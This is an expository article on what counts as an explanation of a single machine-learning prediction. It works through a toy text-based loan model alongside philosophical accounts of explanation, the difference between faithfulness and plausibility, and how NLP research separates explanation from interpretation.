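# What counts as an explanation of a single model prediction

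## One prediction and the person who asks about it

In the plainest use of the word, an explanation of a single model prediction is what someone tells a person who asks why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. The question comes up wherever people act on such outputs. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) discusses, among other uses, lenders who use language-processing models to handle credit applications and physicians who use them to help with diagnosis. When the output goes against someone, that person may well ask why, and in some cases the law gives them a right to an answer. Researchers have produced many techniques for answering, but they have not agreed on what the answer must be like, or even on how an "explanation" differs from an "interpretation".

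A model is a computation that turns an input into an output using numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training procedure set beforehand by working through many examples. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, the input is a text, which software first cuts into tokens, the basic units that the model handles. A token may be a word, a single character or a fragment of a word, and the university course *Tokenization* (2026) covers all three. From the tokens the model computes a score, a number that expresses how strongly the input indicates some outcome, and a rule converts the score into a prediction such as "refuse" or "approve". Practitioners call any output of this kind a prediction, even when it has nothing to do with the future.

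### A toy loan model

Suppose a lender asks applicants for a short statement of their circumstances, and one of them writes: "I lost my job in May but started a new one in June." The lender's model is about as simple as a text model can be. It starts from a score of −0.5, adds 2.0 if the word "lost" occurs and subtracts 1.0 if the word "new" occurs. No other word has any effect. For this statement the score is

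−0.5 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 0.5

A score of this kind can be any number, positive or negative, so the model passes it through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1 and lets the lender read the result as a probability. Here σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model puts the probability of refusal at 0.62. The lender refuses every application with a probability above 0.5, and this applicant does not get her loan. (The score of 0.5 and the cut-off of 0.5 have nothing to do with each other. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero.)

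The technique is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) introduces it with a film review. The example model has six features, including the number of positive words in the review (weight 2.5) and the number of negative words (weight −5.0). The weighted sum for the sample review is 0.833, which the logistic function converts to a 0.70 probability that the reviewer liked the film. The loan model works the same way with two features, and its starting value of −0.5 corresponds to the textbook's bias term.

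Because only two words matter, the loan model can produce only four results:

| The statement contains | Score | Probability of refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lost" and "new" | 0.5 | 0.62 | refuse |
| "lost" only | 1.5 | 0.82 | refuse |
| "new" only | −1.5 | 0.18 | approve |
| neither word | −0.5 | 0.38 | approve |

Every applicant who writes "lost" is refused a loan, including one who lost an umbrella, and everyone else gets one. The word "new" changes the probability but never the decision. These facts completely describe the model's behavior, and some of them are easy to miss when looking only at the weights.

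No sensible lender would use a model this small, and real models are far larger. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) write in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that deep neural networks, the kind behind modern language software, contain up to billions of parameters. The figure has since grown, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a language model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion. These networks still resemble the small model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a neural network can be seen as a series of stacked logistic regression classifiers. They add that a language model also classifies, because it treats each word in its vocabulary as a possible class for the text so far and predicts the next word.

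The toy loan model is useful because its computation is known, so anyone can check a proposed explanation of its prediction against three numbers. An explanation of a prediction by a model with a trillion weights can't be checked this directly, because even experts cannot follow the computation.

### Some basic terms

An explanation is *local* if it gives the reasons for one decision, and *global* if it describes how the model behaves in general. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) illustrates local explanation with the question of why a lender rejected a particular loan application. In the toy example, the sum that led to 0.5 is a local explanation, and the table of four results is a global one.

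Explanations also differ in where they come from. A *built-in* explanation is part of the model itself, as when a model is simple enough for a person to read the reasons directly from it. An *after-the-fact* explanation ("post-hoc" in the literature) comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. The toy model allows both. A person can look up its weights, or can delete "lost" from the statement and, without looking inside the model, see the probability of refusal drop from 0.62 to 0.18. Luo and colleagues also count text that a model generates while making its prediction as built-in, even if the process that generates the text is opaque.

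Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "We refused your application because you were out of work for a month." She would probably believe it, but it is false, because nothing in the model represents employment or the length of a month. The letter is high in *plausibility*, which is how convincing a person finds an explanation, and low in *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

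*Simulatability* is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict what the model will do on other inputs. To measure it, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, have an observer (in their experiments, another language model) guess how the model will answer a new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's score is the change in accuracy. The lender's letter would score badly. Anyone who trusted it would expect a refusal for "My contract ended in May and I have been out of work since", but the model approves this statement, which contains neither "lost" nor "new".

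Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps the user achieve their goal. An explanation's utility depends on who the user is.

### Who asks, and what for

Four people might ask about the refused loan, and they want different things from the answer. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts askers by their knowledge of the subject matter, their knowledge of the technology and their goals, and this scheme fits the loan case well.

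The applicant knows little about lending and less about machine learning. She wants to understand the decision, and perhaps to contest it or find out what would get her a different result next time. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, likewise gives the affected user two questions, why the outcome occurred and what could change it. These are separate questions, and the toy example shows how much they can differ. Avoiding the word "lost" could change the model's decision, but telling her to do so would be absurd financial advice.

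The loan officer knows lending well but has no technical training, and has to decide whether to follow the model or overrule it. If the officer learns that the refusal depends on the single word "lost", and can see from the statement that the applicant was back at work within about a month, the officer has good grounds to overrule the model. The officer and the applicant are both end users, meaning people without training in machine learning who use a model's output or are affected by it.

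The developer, who knows the technology and may know little about loans, sees the refusal as a possible bug. It would help the developer to learn that the model counts the word "lost" against an applicant in any context, even when the applicant lost an umbrella, because the developer could then change the model. The regulator, who knows a moderate amount about both the technology and loans compared with the others, wants to check that the lender is fair and follows the rules. This may not require knowing the reasons behind any one decision. Calderon and Reichart observe that a regulator might only need to establish that the model performs about equally well for two groups of people.

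The same split appears in a less artificial case, the fraud-detection system described in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which weighs 87 features of each transaction with 250 decision trees. Compliance officers and regulators want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment long afterwards. Even perfect logs would be of little help to analysts working through a queue of flagged transactions. The analysts want to see which features mattered, in a form that lets them overrule the system quickly and correctly, but a quick summary of that kind would not satisfy an auditor.

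Dhar and colleagues note that one person can hold several of these roles, as when a developer audits a model. People in the applicant's position also do not always ask what a designer would expect. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited at a job agency and at an apartment complex that mostly houses retirees. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts people's employment prospects or a health wristband for elderly care, and had to decide whether it should be used. They could ask a researcher any questions, which the researcher answered aloud. Participants who thought the system risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Participants became more confident in their decisions after hearing the answers, but had trouble judging how much they had understood.

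The study is small, and its participants were deciding whether to adopt a system rather than responding to a refusal they had just received. Still, it gives some reason to suspect that people who ask "why was I refused?" sometimes want to know why a lender is judging them by a word count, which a list of weights doesn't explain.

### Four questions to settle beforehand

Luo and colleagues wrote their survey with ordinary users in mind, and they advise anyone building an interpretable model to settle four points before choosing a method. They take the points from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed them as hypotheses about what makes different tasks need similar explanations, so the list is more a sensible checklist than an established finding.

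Calderon and Reichart hold that clients and customers need local explanations, which cover a single instance, because they care about decisions that affect them directly. They hold that scientists and business decision-makers are generally better served by global explanations, which cover how the whole model works. The applicant, like a customer, needs a local explanation. The division is not absolute, since a regulator who collects enough local explanations may start to see a general pattern in them.

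How suitable an explanation is depends partly on how much time the user has. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a hospital bedside, where the user must grasp the explanation quickly, with an inquiry into discrimination, where someone may willingly spend hours on it. A loan officer with forty files to get through is closer to the first case, while the applicant may have a whole evening for a letter that matters to her. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) found no work that reported real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation.

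How useful an explanation is depends partly on what the user already knows. Luo and colleagues remark that regression weights have a reputation for being interpretable, but only to people who know some regression, whereas people with no training can often follow a drawing of a decision tree. If the loan applicant is told that "lost" has a weight of 2.0, she may fairly ask what the 2.0 measures. The model's score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 2.0 multiplies the odds of refusal by e², or about 7.4. That is exact but nearly useless to her. The toy model has only two weights to report, but a method that assigns a number to every token of a long statement would give her hundreds, and Calderon and Reichart warn that such scores can overwhelm end users as the text grows. Knowledge of the subject matters too. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that experienced people group individual facts into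 larger units, as a clinician groups autism and ADHD under developmental conditions. A loan officer would presumably group "lost my job" with "made redundant", but the toy model treats them as having nothing in common.

Luo and colleagues treat the question of which part of a problem an explanation must cover as a practical one. Nobody can explain every judgement a self-driving car might make in every situation, so the builder should choose the systems or situations that matter and explain those. Doshi-Velez and Kim base their answer on why anyone needs explanations at all. They argue that software that sorts post by postal code needs none, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem so thoroughly that they trust the results. People need explanations when a system's builders could not write down everything they wanted from it. A lender may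 want a fair model, for instance, but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode completely. An explanation can then help someone notice what the specification left out, and what it should cover depends on where that gap is.

For the refused applicant, the gap could be in several places: a clerk may have mistyped her statement, the cut-off of 0.5 may be too strict, or the weight on "lost" may reflect a quirk in the lender's past loans. The sum −0.5 + 2.0 − 1.0 fully accounts for the step from her words to the score, but it doesn't explain why "lost" adds 2.0. Anyone who wanted to know that would have to look at the examples used to train the model.

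## What makes an answer an explanation

A developer who recites the sum −0.5 + 2.0 − 1.0 to the refused applicant has told her something true. Whether the developer has explained the refusal depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers debated long before text models existed. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) applies their theories to neural networks. It begins with a structure that the theories share: a thing to be explained (the *explanandum*), something that explains it (the *explanans*), and a link between them. Here the explanandum is the fact that the model refused this application, and the explanans could be the weights together with the words of the statement. The theories disagree mostly about what kind of link is enough.

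### Laws, probabilities and mechanisms

The modern debate starts with the *deductive-nomological* account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits its most influential statement to the philosopher Carl Hempel. On this account the link is a logical deduction, and at least one premise must be a law without which the conclusion would not follow. A steel ball moves across a flat table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close. The loan model fits the pattern well:

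1. The score is −0.5, plus 2.0 if the statement contains "lost", minus 1.0 if it contains "new".
2. The lender refuses an application if the logistic function turns its score into a probability above 0.5.
3. This statement contains "lost" and "new".
4. Therefore the lender refuses this application.

The first two premises serve as laws because they hold for every statement, not just hers. They aren't laws of nature, since the developer could change them, but Erasmus and colleagues require only something law-like.

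A familiar problem with this account is that it allows irrelevant details. The lender could add that the statement is thirteen words long, and the deduction would still be valid. Erasmus and colleagues discuss the standard philosophical example, in which someone explains why salt dissolves and adds that the salt is under a magic spell. They accept that the remark makes the explanation worse, but hold that it is still an explanation.

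In an *inductive-statistical* explanation, the premises only make the outcome probable. A mutated BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, so the fact that a patient carries one helps to explain her illness. By contrast, the lender refuses everything above 0.5, so the applicant's 0.62 makes her refusal certain. Erasmus and colleagues use the statistical account to explain why a model's outputs are usually right. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. It agreed with experts on 77% of test images across four categories, and on 90% once a hospital had put it to use. The training procedure and the 41,479 training images are the premises that explain this accuracy. Explaining why a model is usually right does not explain why it refused a particular applicant, whose case may be one of its errors.

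The *causal-mechanical* account, due to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, emphasizes causes instead of argument. Explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, by citing the processes that led to it and where they interacted. For example, noise cancellation happens because a sound wave meets its mirror image. For the loan, the explanation would trace how the software read the statement, matched two words in it and combined three numbers.

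According to *new mechanist* accounts, which developed mainly around the life sciences, an explanation describes the parts of a system and what they do, without gaps, from a starting condition to a final one. A textbook diagram of how a cell builds a protein is a typical example. The loan model has word detectors, weights, a logistic function and a cut-off, and a diagram could show how they turn a statement into a decision.

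Mechanists disagree about how much detail such a diagram needs. Erasmus and colleagues allow anything from a coarse picture of input and output to the circuitry, and recommend stopping at the network's nodes and layers unless there is reason to think the hardware matters. Many mechanists would reject the coarse picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that a clinical trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Similarly, "The word 'lost' caused the refusal" gives a cause but no mechanism, though it may be most of what the applicant wants.

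### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward's account allows for claims like that one. He says an explanation shows how the outcome depends on the factors it cites, so that someone who has it can work out what would have happened if things had been different. By this test the refusal depends on "lost", because removing that word alone would get the applicant her loan. It doesn't depend on "new", because removing that word would change only the probability, or on the statement's length, because changing that alone changes nothing.

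The same test rules out the reason given in the lender's false letter, a month out of work. Changing "June" to "December" in her statement lengthens that to seven months, but the score is still 0.5.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, uses Woodward's idea to separate knowing why from understanding why. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming. If that person can't say what a massive volcanic eruption would do to temperatures, Páez would say that they do not yet understand it. An applicant who has heard only that "lost" caused the refusal is in a similar position. She may have no idea whether "my job ended" would have gone down any better. (It would have.)

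Erasmus and colleagues concede that Woodward's account may be better at excluding irrelevant material. But they object to its suggestion that explanations should be "deeper or more satisfying" than those the older accounts supply. They think these qualities are reasons to prefer one explanation to another, but don't determine whether something is an explanation.

### A list of every weight

Erasmus and colleagues reject the common claim that the most accurate models are the least explainable. Their argument is easiest to follow for the deductive account. Suppose a law L and some facts E together entail that the model refuses the application. If we replace L with a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail it, the refusal still follows. The longer version is still a deduction from laws, so by definition it is still an explanation. For the toy model, the smaller laws might describe how the software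 compares letters, stores numbers and adds them. The result would be tedious to read, but its steps would be just as valid.

They make the same argument about the other accounts. A causal story with more processes is still a causal story, and a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism. Extra statistical premises can change the probability of the outcome, and lowering it weakens the explanation, but the kind of inference stays the same.

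It follows that a complete list of a network's weights and connections, together with the input and the rule for choosing an output, explains any one of its classifications. Erasmus and colleagues say this explicitly about the mammogram network. A model like Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, and reading them out at one per second would take almost 89,000 years. Erasmus and colleagues would say that this list is an explanation no one can understand, because they think complexity makes an explanation harder to understand without making it any less of an explanation. They admit that this commits them to counting many bad explanations as explanations.

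Páez denies that such a list would explain a specific decision. He argues in part that developers build randomness into the selection of data and into training, so nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths inside it. This argument seems to confuse how the network got its weights with how those weights produce a decision. Random events in training may help to explain why the weight on "lost" came out at 2.0 and not 1.7. But the weight is already 2.0 when the applicant applies, and the step from there to her refusal is arithmetic. Páez also argues that inspecting all the weights would not let us *understand* the decision, but Erasmus and colleagues already accept that.

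A more awkward objection comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose account, like theirs, leaves out the audience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's 2023 article, he begins with everything that causally influenced an event, then removes or weakens each premise that isn't needed to derive it. A full physical description of a breaking window would include what determined the shape of each shard, but nearly all of that description can be removed if the question is only why the window broke. In the loan example, the presence of "new" can be removed because the model would have refused her without it. The exact weight of "lost", 2.0, can be removed too. Any weight above 1.5 would have led to refusal, because the starting value and "new" can subtract only 1.5 between them. The explanation that remains is that the statement contains "lost" and the model weights this word heavily enough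 to outweigh everything else. For Strevens, the full list is therefore raw material for an explanation, whether or not anybody can understand it.

### Explaining to somebody

The discussion so far treats an explanation as independent of any audience, but many writers think that it has to be addressed to someone. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, from pragmatic theories, on which it is a good answer for an explainer to give to an audience. Since audiences differ in what they know, pragmatic theories usually allow one event to have several explanations.

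Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the best-known case for this view. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and finds that people seldom want the complete cause of an event. They select one or two of many causes and tailor the explanation to what they think the listener already believes. They also find statistics unsatisfying. If the lender told the applicant that it refuses most people whose statements resemble hers, she would still want to know why it refuses those people.

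Miller therefore separates finding causes from explaining. A program that extracts and displays a causal chain has done what he calls causal attribution, and the person looking at the chain may or may not get an explanation from it. He also reports that most researchers no longer accept the deductive and statistical accounts as theories of everyday explanation. Erasmus and colleagues were writing about scientific explanation, so this doesn't quite refute them. But a letter to a refused applicant has more in common with everyday explanation than with a journal article.

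*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) goes further and argues that no sentence, picture or example is an explanation in itself. The explainer and the listener have to reach common ground, and a text that doesn't produce understanding hasn't explained anything. By this standard, "the weight on 'lost' is 2.0" could explain the refusal to the developer but not to the applicant. A lender that sends out thousands of identical letters could not tell from the text alone whether they were explanations.

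Erasmus and colleagues agree that understanding something requires being able to explain it, but they reply that explaining it need not require understanding it. They suggest that learners constantly explain things they do not understand. The argument works only if understanding always requires an explanation, and Páez rejects that premise. A mechanical model of the solar system can help someone understand why planets seem to move backwards in the sky, even if that person could never put the reason into words. A subway map distorts every distance and still helps people understand the network.

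Páez is an odd ally for the pragmatists because he doesn't want to loosen the definition of explanation. He warns that if everything that helps people understand a model counts as an explanation, the word will stop meaning anything. He keeps the strict philosophical sense, in which an explanation must be true, but doubts that opaque models can be explained in that sense. He proposes that researchers aim at understanding instead, which can involve some falsehood. For example, an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge relies on a theory that is strictly false, but it would be strange to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

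The weakness of tying explanation to an audience is that a false answer can satisfy the audience. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to win someone's trust might, in some cases, do better with a convincing explanation than with the true cause. If an answer only had to satisfy the applicant, the lender's false letter would be a better explanation than the truth about the word "lost", which is likely to annoy her. To avoid this result, a pragmatic theory must separately require that explanations be true.

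### Refused rather than what?

Miller thinks his most important finding is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why when something surprises them, because they had expected something else. He borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, *fact* for what happened and *foil* for the alternative the asker has in mind. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat was an equally good reason to do that.

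The applicant might ask, "Why did the model refuse me rather than approve me?" A good answer is that "lost" pushed the probability up to 0.62, "new" was not enough to bring it down, and the lender's cut-off is 0.5. The cut-off belongs in the answer because she would have got the loan if it had been 0.65.

Or she might ask, "Why me and not my neighbour, who wrote only that she had a new job?" The model gave the neighbour a probability of 0.18. The lender applied the same cut-off to both women, so citing it doesn't answer her question, just as citing the heat didn't help the person asking about the air conditioning. Both women also wrote "new", which leaves "lost" to explain the difference.

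A different comparison can also change which word explains the score. Suppose she hears about a man who wrote only that he had lost his job, and asks why the model put him at 0.82 and her at 0.62. They both wrote "lost", so the answer has to be "new". Miller also describes contrasts over time. If the lender had approved the same statement last year, the answer might be that it has since retrained the model, which doesn't involve any of her words.

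A contrast usually makes the answer shorter. Miller imagines a program that identifies small creatures in photographs. To explain why the program labelled one a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that it has six legs. A full explanation of the label would also have to mention the creature's eyes, wings and lack of a stinger. But Miller points out that people often don't state the alternative. The alternative is fairly easy to guess for a loan model with two possible outcomes, although the applicant may instead be comparing herself with her neighbour. Guessing is much harder for a model that answers medical questions in free text, because it could have written countless other things. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification of contrasts Miller uses, hold that there isn't always an alternative, because some people ask out of plain curiosity and want the whole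 causal chain.

Páez distinguishes between two kinds of answer that researchers often call contrastive explanations. "Because your statement contains 'lost'" answers the question "Why refused rather than approved?", which is about what actually happened. TheQuestion "What would have got me approved?" is about something that did not happen, and Páez would call its answer a counterfactual statement, not an explanation.

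### The charge that these tools explain nothing

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that much of what explainable AI produces is not explanation. Their criticism is directed at after-the-fact methods for complex models. They hold that scientific explanations establish how facts are related, typically by identifying causes, and that most explainable-AI output only reports associations.

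Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a loan model. Suppose LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around a single prediction to estimate which features mattered, picks out the applicant's age. This does not show that age affects anyone's ability to repay. Age could be a proxy for something else, or the model could be repeating an old bias in the lender's data. Age may even have no statistical relation to repayment, and the model may use it only to correct for its effect on other features. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that tools like LIME explain "the model, not the world". They add that a faithful account of a complex model is too complicated for users, and that simplifying it enough for them makes it unfaithful.

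The best reply is that the applicant asked why the model refused her, and whether people who lose their jobs repay less often is a separate question. Afroogh and colleagues say that a causal explanation must identify relations that would still hold if someone intervened. The claim about "lost" meets this requirement, because deleting the word from any statement that contains it always changes the decision from refusal to approval. Afroogh and colleagues also concede that a tool may correctly identify causes inside a model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the mechanisms inside trained networks, try to do this by experiment. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes, they disable or alter internal components and observe how the model's behavior changes. This is ordinary scientific causal explanation, applied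 to software.

The dilemma is also weaker than it looks, because an explanation can be both simple and completely faithful. For the loan model, one such explanation is "Your statement contains 'lost', and this model refuses everyone who uses that word." It is short because it leaves out what made no difference, as Strevens recommends, and nothing in it is false. Whether anyone can find such short, true explanations for a network with a trillion weights is an open empirical question.

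*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) offers a more permissive defence, drawing on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory need not be literally true if it fits what people can observe and is useful to them. That standard may be good enough for an engineer, but it is risky for the applicant. If "lost" and "job" had always appeared together in past statements, a theory that attributed the prediction to "job" would fit the lender's records perfectly, and she would get the wrong reason. Only a new kind of statement, such as one about a lost umbrella, would reveal the error.

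The criticism does apply to answers that treat facts about the model as facts about the world. Afroogh and colleagues point out that companies sell these tools for medicine and finance, and that words like "reasons" encourage people to think the tools identify real causes. An applicant who learns that her age counted against her will probably conclude that older borrowers default more. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask whether a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are together enough to justify a claim about the world. In the loan case they are not. Even if the model forecasts defaults well and the explanation describes exactly how the word "lost" affected the prediction, we still might not know whether losing a job causes people to default.

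### Common ground

The two camps agree on more than their arguments suggest. Erasmus and colleagues observe that pragmatists accept the basic structure, in which one thing explains another through some link, and only add conditions to it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) reports broad agreement that the goal of explaining is understanding, although researchers know little about how to define understanding. Erasmus and colleagues share this goal and propose reaching it through interpretation, by which they mean converting explanations that people can't follow into ones they can. Both sides also value truth. Miller considers it important, and Páez, who tolerates simplified stand-ins for a model, wants them to be as faithful as possible, with their limits stated openly.

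So neither camp has reason to approve of the letter about a month out of work, and neither would send the applicant a list of weights. But if a lender has the list on file and has told her nothing, Erasmus and colleagues would say that it has an explanation and needs to find her a better one, while Mueller and colleagues would say that it has not explained anything yet.

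## How explanation differs from interpretation in NLP research

When a lender replaces an explanation that the applicant can't follow with one she can, Erasmus and colleagues call the replacement an interpretation. Many NLP researchers instead use "interpretation" and "explanation" interchangeably. Those who separate them disagree about which comes first, which is more technical and which one the applicant should get. *XAI Handbook*, a 2021 paper on explainable AI (XAI) by Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, tabulates definitions from twelve sources, only two of which define both words.

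### Two words for one thing

Luo and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms unless they state otherwise, and say that this reflects general usage in the field. The choice of word depends largely on discipline, since machine learning researchers tend to write "interpretability" and human-computer interaction researchers tend to write "explainability". Calderon and Reichart also report that much of the NLP literature uses the terms interchangeably.

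Treating "explanation" and "interpretation" as synonyms is convenient for anyone collecting techniques, who needs papers of both kinds, but it causes trouble when someone has to decide whether the lender has done enough. Luo and colleagues adopt Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as, roughly, the ability to explain or present predictions in terms a human can understand. Because the definition itself uses the word "explain", it can't be used to determine what explaining requires. A lender with readable weights on file could call its model interpretable and therefore conclude that it has explained the refusal, without writing to the applicant.

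### A typical refusal and this refusal

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes interpretation from explanation. An interpretation maps an abstract concept "into a domain that the human can make sense of". The concept is usually a class, such as "refuse", which is only a number inside the model. People can make sense of texts and images, but not of the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words. An explanation is the collection of features in an understandable domain that contributed to one particular decision, such as highlighted words in a text.

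To interpret a class, they search for a prototype, an input that the model associates strongly with that class. One way is to find the input x that maximizes

log p(ω | x) − λ‖x‖²

where p(ω | x) is the probability that the model gives to class ω, and the second term penalizes inputs far from zero, by an amount that the researcher sets with λ. Suppose we code a loan statement as 1 for each word it contains and 0 for each word it doesn't, so that the penalty simply counts words. As long as λ is fairly small, the prototype of a refusal is then the one-word statement "lost", with a probability of 0.82. Any other word would add to the penalty without making refusal more likely.

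No applicant writes like that, and Montavon and colleagues admit that prototypes found this way often look unnatural. They suggest replacing the penalty with a term that rewards realistic inputs, which for the loan model might produce "I lost my job". But they warn that a realism term too closely fitted to past data can hide a model's faults. For example, "I lost my job" makes the loan model look sensible, but a reader who saw only the word "lost" might suspect that the model would also refuse someone who lost an umbrella.

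The explanation concerns only this applicant's statement. One method multiplies each feature's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes. This gives 2.0 for "lost", −1.0 for "new" and zero for everything else. The gradient alone doesn't measure what a feature contributed to the score. For the neighbour who wrote only that she had a new job, the gradient for "lost" is still 2.0, because adding the word would raise her score. Multiplying by the feature's value, which is zero in her case, correctly gives "lost" a contribution of zero.

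This usage helps separate "What does the model treat as a refusal?" from "Why did it refuse her?" Its weakness is that neither definition involves a listener, so a printout with "lost" in red and "new" in blue would count as an explanation even if nobody told her which color was bad.

### Making an explanation easier to follow

Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations, in their sense of the word, in three ways. A *total* interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including what it explains, whereas a *partial* one can explain the same thing better. In their mammogram network example of a total interpretation, an explanation mentions an unfamiliar variable v throughout, and someone looks up its meaning and replaces it everywhere with "radiologically white tissue".

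An interpretation is *local* if it covers only some of the cases that the original covers. For example, if a network outputs the absolute value of any number, a local interpretation for positive inputs is the simpler rule that the output equals the input. An interpretation can also be *approximative*, if it substitutes a simpler function with similar outputs, or *isomorphic*, if it expresses the same thing in a more familiar form. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score how much each feature mattered to a prediction, give interpretations that are both local and approximative.

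In the loan case, a lender could replace the weights with the rule "This model refuses every statement that contains 'lost'." This interpretation accounts for the same refusal, but it is partial because it leaves out "new". Whether it is exact depends on what it is supposed to explain, since it gets every decision right but can't reproduce the difference between 0.62 and 0.82.

The scheme is useful for asking what was lost in simplifying an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues note that a decision tree can imitate a neural network arbitrarily closely, but that trees made from useful networks tend to be very large. Pruning a tree makes it easier to read but less accurate. The scheme fits less well when a researcher has only LIME's scores and has never seen the model's weights, because the researcher never had the explanation that the scores supposedly interpret.

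### Evidence and what it means

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, make interpretation an ingredient of explanation. Take a model M, an input x and a prediction ŷ. A method ξ (the Greek letter xi) extracts some evidence e:

e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

The evidence could be weights, gradients or anything else that gives objective information about how the model works. An interpretation g then assigns it a meaning, and the result is the explanation E, which answers somebody's why-question:

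E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

For the refused applicant, the evidence is the weights of 2.0 for "lost" and −1.0 for "new". The interpretation is that a positive weight counts towards refusal, and a larger one counts more. Applying this interpretation to her statement gives the explanation "The word 'lost' counted most."

Now suppose a clerk assumes that positive numbers favor applicants. The clerk would tell her, from the same weights, that "new" counted against her. The evidence is correct both times, and the false explanation comes only from the interpretation. Rizzo and colleagues hold that evidence has no inherent meaning and that an interpretation is a hypothesis, which should be testable. They also worry about the source of these hypotheses, because people tend to explain behavior by attributing beliefs and intentions. A researcher who does this to a model may end up with a convincing account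 of a process that never took place.

They sketch a way to score an explanation's faithfulness:

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

The sum runs over the steps of the model's computation that involve the evidence. For each step i, φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes the step, and εᵢ is how much the evidence can reveal about it. They offer this formula only as an example, and measuring ε is a problem. For attention weights, discussed below, they propose setting ε to the share of the model's parameters involved. By that standard, the weight on "lost" would have an ε of one third because it is one of the loan model's three numbers, even though it determines every decision.

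Palacio and colleagues use the same two layers but label them differently. They define an explanation as a process of describing facts, such as parameters or gradients, in a way that helps people understand, and interpretation as assigning meaning to the explanation. A heatmap, which colors parts of the input by their scores, is an explanation in this sense, and agreeing that red stands for high scores is part of the interpretation. Their "explanation" is therefore close to what Rizzo and colleagues call evidence.

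### Finding out and telling

Calderon and Reichart define an interpretability method as any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of an NLP system. In their account, explaining also requires communicating those insights to the people concerned in terms they can understand. For example, computing SHAP values is an interpretability method, while plotting the values and showing someone how to read the plot is an explanation.

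A developer who deletes "lost" from the applicant's statement and sees the probability of refusal fall has used an interpretability method. If the developer only records the result in a notebook, they have not explained the prediction to anyone. The explanation is a letter saying that the applicant's statement contains "lost" and that the model refuses everyone who uses that word. Rizzo and colleagues would place the explanation earlier, before its delivery, because they treat the text or chart that reaches the user as a separate component, the "explanation user interface".

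This usage helps show who still has work to do. Calderon and Reichart observe that most NLP research concerns how to extract insights, with little attention to how to communicate them. The lender's explanation can be clear and still be wrong, though, and they treat faithfulness as a further requirement, crucial when end users rely on the answer.

### What it means for the person

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) argues that explainability and interpretability are separate requirements and that systems need both. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output. An interpretation gives the output's meaning in context, so that a person can decide what to do. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected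 irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

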